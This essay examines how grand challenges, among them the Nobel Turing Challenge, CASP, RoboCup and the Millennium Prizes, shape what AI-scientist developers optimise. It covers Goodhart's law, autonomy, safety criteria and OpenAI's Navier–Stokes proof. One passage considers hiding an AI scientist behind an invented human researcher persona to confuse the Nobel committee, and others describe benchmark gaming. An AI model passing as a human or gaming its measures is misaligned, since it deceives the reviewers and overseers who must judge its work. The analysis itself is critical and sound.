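# Grand challenges for AI scientists and what they push developers to optimize

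## AI scientists and the use of grand challenges

An AI scientist is an artificial intelligence system that does research with some stated degree of autonomy. It forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments or computations to test them, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses. Researchers in Wales built an early one in the 2000s, a robot that studied yeast.

Developers of AI scientists often work toward a grand challenge, a hard public goal set to draw effort from many groups, with a clear point at which it has been met. Examples include beating the world chess champion and the Nobel Turing Challenge, whose goal is to build machines that make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Such goals change what people work on. It is an open question whether they also change which tests developers run, how much they let a system do unsupervised, what risks they take to finish first, and how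 much attention they have left for safety.

### What counts as an AI scientist

Developers use the label loosely, and a loose label makes a goal easier to reach. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts scientific AI into four classes:

- A scientific assistant supports one or more research activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction.
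- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out computational research in many steps. It may generate ideas, write and run code and draft the report without ever touching the physical world.
- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain, usually to optimise or explore something.
- An AI scientist covers the whole loop, from background knowledge through hypotheses and experiments to revised hypotheses or theories.

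King does not count a self-driving laboratory as an AI scientist, because it can find the best catalyst for a reaction without any hypothesis about why it is the best. He also classifies The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a written paper, as an agentic system despite its name. One of his reasons, that it works only in software, is weak because his own definition covers computational experiments. His other reason is stronger, which is that its findings are incremental and stay close to the code it starts from. Many current systems are co-scientists, which do some steps of research while people do at least one of the others, such as choosing the problem or running the experiment.

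Other surveys use different scales. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has four levels: oracle, assistant, partner and architect. It places Robin, which proposed a new use for an existing drug, at the partner level, also called "full agentic discovery". King lists Robin as lacking a fully automated physical loop. Anyone who claims that a machine has done autonomous science therefore needs to specify which scale they are using.

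King has a stake in the history because he led the project that produced the robot scientists Adam and Eve. Adam, which went into service at the end of 2005, looked for the unidentified genes behind certain yeast enzymes. Its software proposed candidate genes, and its robot arms grew yeast strains that lacked them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Adam confirmed 12 of 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. People verified three of the 12 by hand. Adam also drew one wrong conclusion because its model of yeast left out a class of regulating proteins. Eve screened drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe its main finding, that TNP-470, a compound previously studied against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria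 parasite. Some critics thought "Laboratory Assistant" was a fairer name than "Scientist". *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam's loop as free of human intervention apart from maintenance and supplies. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, nevertheless calls both machines highly automated but "not autonomous", because people had designed the problem and the process in detail.

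### What earlier goals drew effort to

Hiroaki Kitano, who helped found the robot soccer contest RoboCup, holds that the best way to speed up a field is to set a clear mission with an audacious, even provocative, goal. *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, a 2011 paper on game contests, argues that competitions also let researchers compare methods fairly, because everyone works on the same problem and nobody has shaped it to suit a particular algorithm. Four earlier goals have had mixed results.

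Chess led developers to concentrate on fast search, which produced a champion but taught researchers rather little about how people choose a move. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Nearly all commentators then decided that if simple search and a huge database could win at chess, the game had never required intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had complained for years about what the contest left out. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) he wrote that most strong programs still rested mainly on ideas from the 1950s, and he proposed new forms of competition that would serve science better. Battles (2010), in *Chess Match (11)*, quotes his best-known version of the complaint, that the "competitive and commercial aspects" had taken over, as if geneticists had spent the decades after 1910 breeding fruit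 flies for races. In a text on the Deep Blue matches, reproduced on the website of the programming language SWI-Prolog, he added that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player.

RoboCup grew out of Japanese discussions that included a 1992 workshop in Tokyo on grand challenges, according to *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023). Its goal is to build a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050. Michael and Obst (2017), in *BetaRun Soccer Simulation League Team*, point out that soccer, unlike chess, Go and poker, requires teamwork and real-time reactions at the same time. The organisers raise the difficulty every year, which gives teams intermediate goals long before 2050. Even so, *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023) notes that robots are still sparse in daily life. Soccer requires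 few of the skills a robot would need in a kitchen or a hospital ward, and the organisers have since added contests outside soccer.

The design of a contest matters as much as its subject. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) holds that million-dollar challenges, such as a robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, attract attention and creative solutions but lead to "idiosyncratic non-generalizable approaches". It recommends RoboCup, where participants help to write the rules, as a better model. *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2009) is more favourable about DARPA's earlier races for driverless vehicles. It credits them with advancing the state of the art, particularly in systems engineering, although the best entrant in the first race, in 2004, covered less than 12 kilometres. Both judgements can be right, because engineering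 that works well on one course may not carry over to other problems.

The challenge of Go led developers to work on learning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, learned from records of human games, improved by playing against itself and used search to explore possible moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and became stronger without using any human games. The Computer History Museum presents AlphaGo's victory as an example of the rise of deep learning, and the long fondness for such games as a reflection of a view of intelligence that ranks logic above bodily and social skill. Go also has a perfect verifier, a way to check whether a result is right or wrong, because the rules determine the winner immediately and for free. In scientific research, by contrast, Kitano writes that the space of hypotheses is open-ended, data and knowledge are often inaccurate,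 and testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, comes closest to a scientific goal. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given modelling groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The groups predict the structures, and independent assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. According to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*, this rigorous testing spurred structure prediction into a technology now routine in protein engineering and drug design.

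CASP had gaps too. *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence* describes a larger folding problem, which includes what controls the speed of folding and why a protein settles into one state rather than another. CASP addressed the prediction of a protein's structure from its sequence. One of its main scores, GDT, mainly reflects the protein's backbone, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains. Assessors calculate the share of a protein's building blocks that the model places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then average the four figures. A model with shares of 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent scores 70. CASP did not assess the small molecules that bind to proteins, which matter a great deal for drugs, until 2022.

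### Proxies and Goodhart's law

GDT is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. The standard warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes the popular wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The paper adds that deep learning consists of optimising a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to a model's training as well as to the people who build it.

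*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail to track a goal. In the regressional kind, the two correlate imperfectly, so choosing the top score selects partly for luck. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation leads to conditions where the old correlation no longer holds, often with little warning. The causal kind occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, and the adversarial kind when someone games the measure on purpose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) names everyday cases from AI benchmarks: training on public data that contains the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes.

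The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on the kind of error in it. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They model optimization pressure by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and G has four times the variance of ξ, each one-point increase in a high threshold raises the average G by about 0.8 points. However, the correlation between M and G among the cases above the threshold falls towards zero as m rises, so the score still selects good cases but loses its ability to rank them.

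The result reverses when ξ can take extreme values and tends to be largest where G is small. In one worked example, with suitably chosen parameters, doubling the threshold cuts the average real value to a quarter of what it was. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes outcomes going from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more likely relative to extreme successes. Research can fall at either end of this range. A proof checker leaves little room for large errors about whether a proof is valid, while a press release about a new drug leaves a lot of room for large errors.

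A target can also mislead when the measurement has no errors, nobody cheats and every reported result is true. Suppose a group can do only one of two projects. Project A is worth 10, but people can check only 2 of that. Project B is worth 6, and people can check all of it. A group that wants the most value picks A, but a group whose target counts only checked results picks B, because 6 is more than 2, and gives up 4 in total value.

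Picking B may still be sensible, because project A's 10 is only an estimate and the unchecked 8 may turn out to be imaginary. If that 8 is real with probability p and worth nothing otherwise, project A is worth 2 + 8p on average, which beats 6 only when p is above one half. Counting only checked results can therefore make people pass up the better project when they have good grounds to trust what they cannot yet verify, but it protects them when they have no such grounds. The same group would switch to A if a better verifier could confirm 7 of its 10. If developers do choose this way, a target could narrow the range of research topics.

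### Telling whether a target caused a choice

Four kinds of target matter for AI scientists. A discovery goal is a standard of achievement, such as work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and experts judge whether it has been met. A prize is money or honour awarded for solving a stated problem under written rules. A flagship demonstration is a single result that a developer chooses and publishes to show what its system can do. A dated milestone is a promise to reach a capability, such as an automated researcher, by a stated time.

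Any of them might affect the four choices. A group that needs a countable success may prefer tests that give quick results. It may give a system more autonomy because a success is more impressive if the system achieved it alone. If it faces a deadline or a rival, it may accept a risk that it would otherwise study first, or move its safety researchers to other work. Each of these possibilities needs evidence.

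King describes the textbook trial of a fertiliser. If the treated plants grow in one soil and the untreated plants in another, nobody can separate the effect of the fertiliser from that of the soil. Commercial pressure makes the effect of grand challenges on AI developers hard to isolate in the same way, because a company that wants customers and investors has reasons to hurry and to favour striking results even without a grand challenge. King warns that private owners may direct AI scientists towards profitable products, and Kitano expects the choice of problems to reflect the values of whoever pays.

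A challenge's written rules are the firmest evidence of what it tests. CASP's procedures, for example, show what a team had to submit and how assessors scored it, but not what the team would have done without the contest.

Williams and colleagues say they aimed Eve at neglected tropical diseases partly because they faced little competition there from the much better funded drug industry. This explanation is credible because it doesn't flatter anyone, whereas a lofty motive in a product announcement deserves less trust.

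Comparing developers' behaviour before and after a target appears can support the claim that the target influenced them, though timing alone is weak evidence. CASP began to assess small molecules in 2022, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended AlphaFold's protein predictions to include them. The contest may have prompted this change, but demand from drug companies willing to pay for such predictions would explain the timing equally well.

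The best evidence of a grand challenge's effect compares groups that had the target with similar groups that didn't, but such evidence is rare. *Simulation leagues* (2014) cites more than 23,000 search results for "RoboCup" in a research database as a sign of the contest's influence, but the count doesn't show what those researchers would otherwise have studied. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* says the advances in protein folding would have been impossible without the CASP contest and the public archive of known structures. That may be true, but there was no second field with the archive and without the contest to compare.

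Commercial pressure can also lead a company to take up a famous problem, because solving it will sell products. Both the market and the target then explain what its developers choose to build. The target influenced that choice if a different target would have changed it while the market stayed the same. IBM had business reasons to want a celebrated victory in 1997, but many other contests would have served them, so the choice of chess explains why its engineers built a chess machine.

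## Nobel-level discovery as a goal

The best-known discovery goal for AI scientists comes from Kitano (2016). *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* called for a system that could "make major scientific discoveries in biomedical sciences" of a kind worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2021 Kitano widened the goal beyond biomedicine, named it the Nobel Turing Challenge and added a deadline. AI scientists should carry out research autonomously and "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

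Kitano originally argued that biomedical research had grown beyond what the human mind could handle. Scientists were publishing more than a million papers a year, far more than anyone could read. Papers also leave out facts that the reader has to supply. For example, he quotes a sentence from a yeast paper about the protein Msn5 exporting a pair of other proteins from the cell nucleus. The sentence omits where they go and where Msn5 is. Specialists fill such gaps from their own knowledge, and may fill them differently. He hoped that a machine could process the whole literature, identify what was missing and look for it.

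The 2021 challenge has two sub-goals. The first is a highly autonomous research system that makes discoveries at scale. The second is a system that chooses strategically what to study and can explain a discovery to people, including its value, the methods and reasoning behind it, and its social implications.

Kitano chose the Nobel Prize as a symbol, to inspire people and start arguments. He wants machines that produce a continuous flow of discoveries, not just a single prize-winning one. They might do this by practicing science in a way that no human would.

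### The case for testing every hypothesis

Scientists usually pick the question they expect to matter most. In his 2016 paper, Kitano suggests that they do this because time and money are short, and that a machine with plenty of both would have less need to ask the right question and should instead generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, including unlikely ones. He points to chess, where brute force succeeded although early AI researchers had expected it to fail.

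Kitano's main argument is what he calls the horizon problem. Some major discoveries depend on earlier results that looked unimportant at the time, so a search guided by expected significance skips those results and never reaches the discovery. He also argues that discovery consists largely of search and optimisation, and illustrates this with two discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. The work on plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory accidentally used an abnormally high concentration of chemicals, which took the search beyond its normal range. Shinya Yamanaka, who found four factors that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, started with a well-defined goal of obvious medical value. Shirakawa's case gives some support to trying unlikely options, and Yamanaka's to choosing a promising question.

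The value of exhaustive search depends on how rare major discoveries are and how much they are worth. Suppose a laboratory can run 3,000 experiments. If it runs them all on promising questions, and each gives a result worth 5, the total is 15,000. It could instead run three experiments on each of 1,000 unpromising leads. The first two experiments on each lead give results worth 1 apiece. The third gives nothing, except on one lead, where it gives a major discovery worth V. The total is then 2,000 + V, so the second plan is better only if V exceeds 13,000, which is 2,600 times the value of a result from a promising question.

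Under a Nobel-level target, only major discoveries count, so the 3,000 good results add nothing to the calculation and searching through unpromising leads comes out ahead at any value of V. The target favours exhaustive search even when answering the promising questions would do more for science. Cheaper experiments also strengthen Kitano's case, because a laboratory that has run out of promising questions loses little by trying the others.

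Kitano accepts that AI scientists will have limited resources and that researchers need better ways to sample the space of hypotheses. He would begin with hypotheses about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. He cites an analysis of 1,628 papers, which found that robots already on the market could automate 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols, and a robotic system that found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million possible combinations. The robotic system used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each experiment by weighing how well an option should perform against how uncertain the prediction is. Its success supports letting machines choose experiments, but it does not support testing everything.

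Ross King, who helps to organise the challenge, puts more weight on choosing which hypotheses to test. He warns that a million software agents could generate hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, because experiments still need instruments, samples and time. He proposes automated "virtual research councils" that would divide laboratory time among projects according to their cost, importance and expected information, with a share reserved for speculative work. That share would allow laboratories to test some of Kitano's unpromising leads, though not all of them.

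### Passing as a human scientist

Kitano asks whether people could tell a successful AI scientist from a human one. He cites computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as an expert. He also cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met its author. A developer could similarly invent a scientist and register the persona for an ORCID iD, an identification number for researchers. The developer might do this to demonstrate the technology or promote a product. Kitano thinks it would be almost impossible to tell such a persona from a real researcher.

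He therefore considers the challenge "practically achieved" when the Nobel committee has been alerted to possible confusion over who the potential recipients are. This test could be met too early, since a rumour could alert the committee years before any machine had done work worth a prize. It also rewards concealment, because a developer who openly labels its system's work gives the committee no reason for confusion.

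An AI system cannot win a Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, first published in Nature in October 2025, reports that only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. In practice, the science prizes have always gone to individuals, with at most three sharing a prize. If a machine made a prize-worthy discovery, the committee could honour the people who built or ran it, or nobody.

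The Nobel committees rewarded work on AI in 2024. The physics prize went to pioneers of machine learning, and half the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold. King classes AlphaFold as a tool: predictive software that depends on people to define the problem and doesn't run automated experiments or revise hypotheses. A sufficiently useful tool is therefore enough for a company that wants a real Nobel Prize, and it doesn't need to build an autonomous scientist. The eligibility rules also make it easier to give credit for a tool.

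Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that his criteria are that a discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and lead to further scientific understanding. None of these criteria concerns how much of the work a machine did. Impact and new understanding also take time to show, which is one reason committees often wait decades to honour a discovery. If a machine made a great discovery in 2049, it could be long after 2050 before anyone was sure that it had met the 2050 goal.

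### King's criteria for success

The challenge became an organised effort at a workshop in London in February 2020. King now states the goal as developing AI scientists by 2050 that can make major discoveries with a high degree of autonomy, at least as well as the best human scientists and sometimes at Nobel quality. He no longer requires them to win the Nobel Prize. Carnegie Mellon University's 2023 announcement, *3rd Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*, likewise refers to discoveries that "may be worthy" of the prize.

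King replaces the confused committee with nine criteria:

| Criterion | What a judge would ask | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the claim hold up? | An independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Novelty | Did anyone already know the main idea? | A thorough search of earlier work, and a record begun before the result |
| Autonomy | Which scientific decisions did the system make? | A full log of human interventions and the origin of each step |
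| Generality | Does the ability carry over? | Good performance in new fields, with new instruments and tasks |
| Efficiency | How much reliable knowledge came from the resources used? | A comparison of the whole process with people and other algorithms |
| Reproducibility | Does the conclusion survive when others repeat the work? | Replication at other sites, with other methods |
| Explanation | Do people understand more than before? | A controlled study of how people perform with the new knowledge |
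| Safety | Did the system stay within justified limits? | Adversarial tests, an audit and a record of incidents |
| Significance | How important is the result? | The judgement of independent experts, and the effect on later science |

To meet this goal, a system must make a new and important discovery and supply the decisive idea itself rather than retrieve it from existing work. It must work with a high, clearly documented level of autonomy, produce compelling evidence and report the limits of its result. The result must be independently replicated or verified, and the system must be able to repeat the achievement on more than one problem.

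These criteria would disqualify some systems that pass Kitano's test. A developer that hid an AI scientist behind an invented person could mislead the committee, but would fail the documentation criterion unless it later released a complete log. King's version is harder to game, but it is also harder to judge because it gives no weights or pass marks. Two honest judges could disagree about whether a system's autonomy was high enough or its discovery important enough.

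### What each part of the goal rewards

The terms "autonomously", "major", "continuous" and "by 2050" in the goal each favour some kinds of work over others. Developers may ignore these incentives, but anyone who takes the goal seriously will face them.

A challenge that asks for autonomy rewards developers for removing people from the research. Kitano and King usually ask for a high degree of autonomy, but in *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, which followed a workshop in October 2023, they and their colleagues look forward to achievements that machines can "fully" automate. Under the stricter wording, every human check counts against the system. King reduces this problem by grading interventions by their scientific importance. A system loses little credit if a person replaces a bottle of reagent, but most of it if a person supplies the central insight. Approving a hazardous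 experiment contributes no scientific idea, so under this approach a developer could keep such approvals and still claim a high level of autonomy.

The word "major" steers developers toward famous unsolved problems and away from routine work such as checking published results. King's robot Eve helped test published claims about breast cancer. King reports significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable, and evidence that 22 held up under changed conditions. He believes automation is the only feasible way to check a large share of the scientific literature. Such checking could save other researchers years of wasted work, but it would almost never count as a Nobel-quality discovery.

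Requiring a continuous flow of discoveries rewards general systems but only partly guards against luck. Suppose a developer runs 100 projects, each with a 2 per cent chance of producing an impressive result by a fluke. The chance of at least one fluke is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the chance of at least two is about 60 per cent. If the developer has to name a single project in advance, the chance that it succeeds by a fluke is only 2 per cent. King's demand for a record begun before the result is known therefore does more to exclude luck than his demand for a second success.

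Continuity also favours fields where results can be verified quickly. Kitano writes that the cycle of generating and testing hypotheses sets the pace of the whole process. A system that studies enzymes in yeast can complete many cycles before one that studies ageing in people gets its first result, so a developer that wants steady output has a reason to choose yeast.

A deadline favours discoveries that people can recognise quickly, but 2050 is probably too distant to strongly affect anyone's decisions in 2026. Kitano had already used the same year for RoboCup. King writes that progress is ahead of schedule. Kitano describes stages on the way to the goal, from tools for single tasks to systems that choose their own questions, but gives no dates for them, so nobody can check King's claim against a timetable. King also writes that no existing system has the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy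 of a first-rate human scientist, which is compatible with being ahead of schedule because 24 years remain.

### Other versions of the goal

Other researchers and executives use the Nobel Prize, or discoveries of similar rank, to mean different things. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His definition describes an ability, so a developer could argue from test scores that its system qualifies, whereas Kitano's goal requires new knowledge that survives scrutiny.

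Hassabis has suggested giving a system only what physicists knew shortly before Albert Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. Because the answer is known, judges would not have to wait for experiments or argue about the importance of the result. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. King considers a test with a cut-off date stronger than an ordinary rediscovery, which the system may reproduce from its training data, but he warns that later knowledge could still reach the system indirectly. He ranks tests on unsolved problems highest.

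*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) proposed seven rediscoveries of this kind. In one, a system must infer Kepler's laws of planetary motion from the positions of objects in the night sky. In another, it must find Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism using a simulator, without prior knowledge of calculus. The system may use mathematical software but may not train on human writing that could reveal the answer. Yin compares the tests to beating an amateur at Go before taking on the world champion.

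The precautions against leaks limit what such tests can cover. Yin leaves out chemistry, biology and geology because they need contact with the physical world or offer too few observations. That excludes the biomedical research Kitano wanted to begin with. A simulator also follows equations that people wrote, so a system that recovers them has had clean, unlimited data that nature rarely provides. Developers who optimised for these tests would become good at finding compact laws in tidy data but learn little about running a laboratory.

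Sam Rodriques, who heads the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, has the shortest timetable. He told Scientific American that AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize "by 2030 at the latest". He describes three waves, in which AI first assists scientists with particular tasks, then develops and evaluates hypotheses from literature and data, and finally asks its own questions and runs its own experiments without needing a human. FutureHouse is aiming for the third wave. He expects the breakthrough in materials science or in a disease such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's, where there are large open problems and an unmet need. In the same article, King called success almost certain but was unsure whether it would take ten years or fifty.

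Many people at the leading companies share Rodriques's expectation. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do.

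The staff may be better informed, since they work with the technology every day. Among people who use AI at work, Sacher and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the staff, but only 26 per cent of other adults, said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff also chose to join an AI company and may gain from its success, and either could make them optimistic. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It shows that most of the people building one company's systems expect Nobel-level discovery within a few years, which is soon enough to affect their current plans. The question was about what AI will be able to do, so a respondent could say yes while expecting human scientists to direct the work.

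### Objections from Kambhampati and Gil

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that AI can speed up science but regards the idea that a machine will make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists as hype. According to Scientific American, he argues that researchers draw on lived experience to work out basic principles and ask new questions, while AI systems know the world only through data that others collected. The article describes a model that could predict how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the physical laws behind the motion.

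One reply is to connect AI to robots so that it gathers its own experience. Kitano would add that a machine need not discover things the way people do. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence against the broader claim that models trained on human writing cannot contribute anything new. Kambhampati's point about the physical world is harder to answer with proofs, because mathematics does not require noticing that an experiment has gone wrong in an unfamiliar way.

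In 2025, AI agents also rarely completed whole research projects. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 agents, which completed particular scientific tasks about 70 per cent of the time but whole projects only 1 per cent of the time. Errors that build up over many steps can produce this gap. If a project has 13 steps, and each succeeds independently 70 per cent of the time, the whole project succeeds about 1 per cent of the time (0.7¹³). If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the project succeeds about 51 per cent of the time. The score on whole projects can therefore rise very quickly as individual steps become more reliable, so Downey's result is weak evidence against a forecast such as Rodriques's.

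Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, supports the goal, and Kitano thanks her for helping to start the challenge, but she objects to the usual route. She thinks an AI scientist will need meta-reasoning, the ability to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning, so that it can judge which experiments are worth doing and revise its theories. She told Scientific American that large language models have drawn attention away from research on such abilities, and she expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain far off if that continues. She believes a billion-dollar government programme for fundamental research would speed up progress considerably.

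King agrees that language models have serious gaps and says they do not even know that they are doing science. Rodriques is betting that further work on current methods will close the gaps. A developer who expects to succeed by 2030 has good reason to improve the models it already has, whereas a distant deadline leaves room for Gil's fundamental work. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett question whether anyone should pursue the goal, because scientists who rely on AI may produce more but understand less.

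### What the proposals say about safety

Kitano's first paper mentions risk only once, at the end, where Kitano leaves open whether AI systems that coordinate large networks of machines and people would make civilisation more robust through their discoveries or more fragile because it depends too heavily on them.

In 2021, Kitano discussed the risks of AI scientists in part of a paragraph. He writes that an AI scientist could make discoveries harmful to people and the planet, and that human experts should command and monitor it to avoid misuse. He adds that greater autonomy may require a strict, enforced ethical guideline, and that the technology will ultimately affect national security "of the highest level". He attributes the danger to the owner, because what the system discovers depends on how the owner uses it, and does not consider a system that causes harm nobody intended. He also expects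 some institutions to give their AI scientists very high autonomy to explore hypotheses that people would not think of. He includes no safety condition in the goal, its two sub-goals or his test of success.

The organisers later paid more attention to the subject. In the Stockholm Declaration, King and colleagues recognise the need for "rigorous oversight, accountability, and safeguards against potential misuse", but they do not say who should provide these or what should happen if they are missing. Ethical and social impacts were on the agenda of a workshop for the challenge, according to *Nobel laureates and AI experts come together to shape the future*, a notice from Chalmers, the Swedish university where King holds a post. The Swedish research programme WASP brought together two Nobel laureates in chemistry, Feigenbaum and several AI researchers for the workshop.

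By 2026 safety had become one of the nine criteria. King holds that a system which reaches a correct result by violating legal, ethical or safety constraints has failed as an AI scientist. He wants emergency stops that work independently of the AI, and human authorisation for hazardous or irreversible actions. He would also require institutions that deploy advanced systems to produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. However, safety appears only in his table of criteria. His written description of a qualifying system covers the discovery, the decisive idea, autonomy, evidence, replication and communication, so a developer could satisfy it without reporting any safety tests.

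## Prize competitions and lists of open problems

Judges decide whether a discovery deserves a Nobel Prize. A prize competition replaces much of that judgement with rules that the sponsor writes in advance. The rules specify what counts as a solution, who checks it and who may receive the money. Some sponsors also limit how much computing power competitors can use, or require winners to publish their methods. These choices affect how people compete. Without a limit on computing power, for instance, a company can improve its chances by buying more.

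The best-known prizes for open problems in mathematics are the Millennium Prizes. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and set aside $1 million for each. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI systems then helped settle two more in less than three months, and the institute had to apply its rules to cases their drafters had not foreseen.

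### Clay's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, requires a complete solution to a problem as officially described, not an answer to a closely related question. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, an answer in either direction qualifies. For the other problems, the institute may also give the prize for a counterexample, or a smaller sum if the counterexample only means that the problem must be reworded.

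A proof must be published in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a published refereeing process. It cannot be submitted directly to the institute. At least two years must then pass, during which mathematicians must rigorously examine the proof and come to generally accept it. The institute may consider the articles, conferences and awards the proof has attracted when judging acceptance. It then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the proof in detail.

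The institute can relax the publishing conditions if experts advise it that a solution is probably correct. This flexibility mattered for Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal. He turned down the prize. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work he considered important to his own.

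Under the 2018 rules, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If so, the institute may name the earlier author in the citation or recommend including that author in the award. It can give the prize to one person or divide it among several solvers or their heirs. It can also withhold the prize, for example if it cannot settle who deserves the credit.

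The rules do not mention AI. They allow "any person" without certain ties to the institute to win. In American law, "person" can include a company, though the reference to heirs suggests that the drafters were thinking of human beings. An AI system is not a person in either sense.

Solvers may use as much computing power as they like, and they need not disclose their prompts, their costs or how much of the work a machine did. The rules include no safety terms. They also don't promise the money to whoever finishes first, and there is a wait of at least two years, so a team gains little under the rules by finishing a week earlier.

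### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statement A covers ordinary unbounded space, and B covers space that repeats periodically in every direction. In statements C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force in the same two settings.

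OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes work that began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The researchers used a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, some of them easier. They divided copies of the model, called agents, into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

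One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. The researchers then thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another.

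A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The whole effort used 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), of which about 130 billion went to work on Navier–Stokes and the rest to other problems.

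The proof establishes statements C and D. It starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force, which creates a vortex that spirals inward. The vortex stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The terms in the equations have to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly, because otherwise the force would have to become infinite.

Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined a problem with no outside force, and some might call the result a loophole. The loophole exists because statement C is not the opposite of statement A. OpenAI's proof didn't rule out that a fluid could break down under a particular outside force and still stay smooth whenever there is none.

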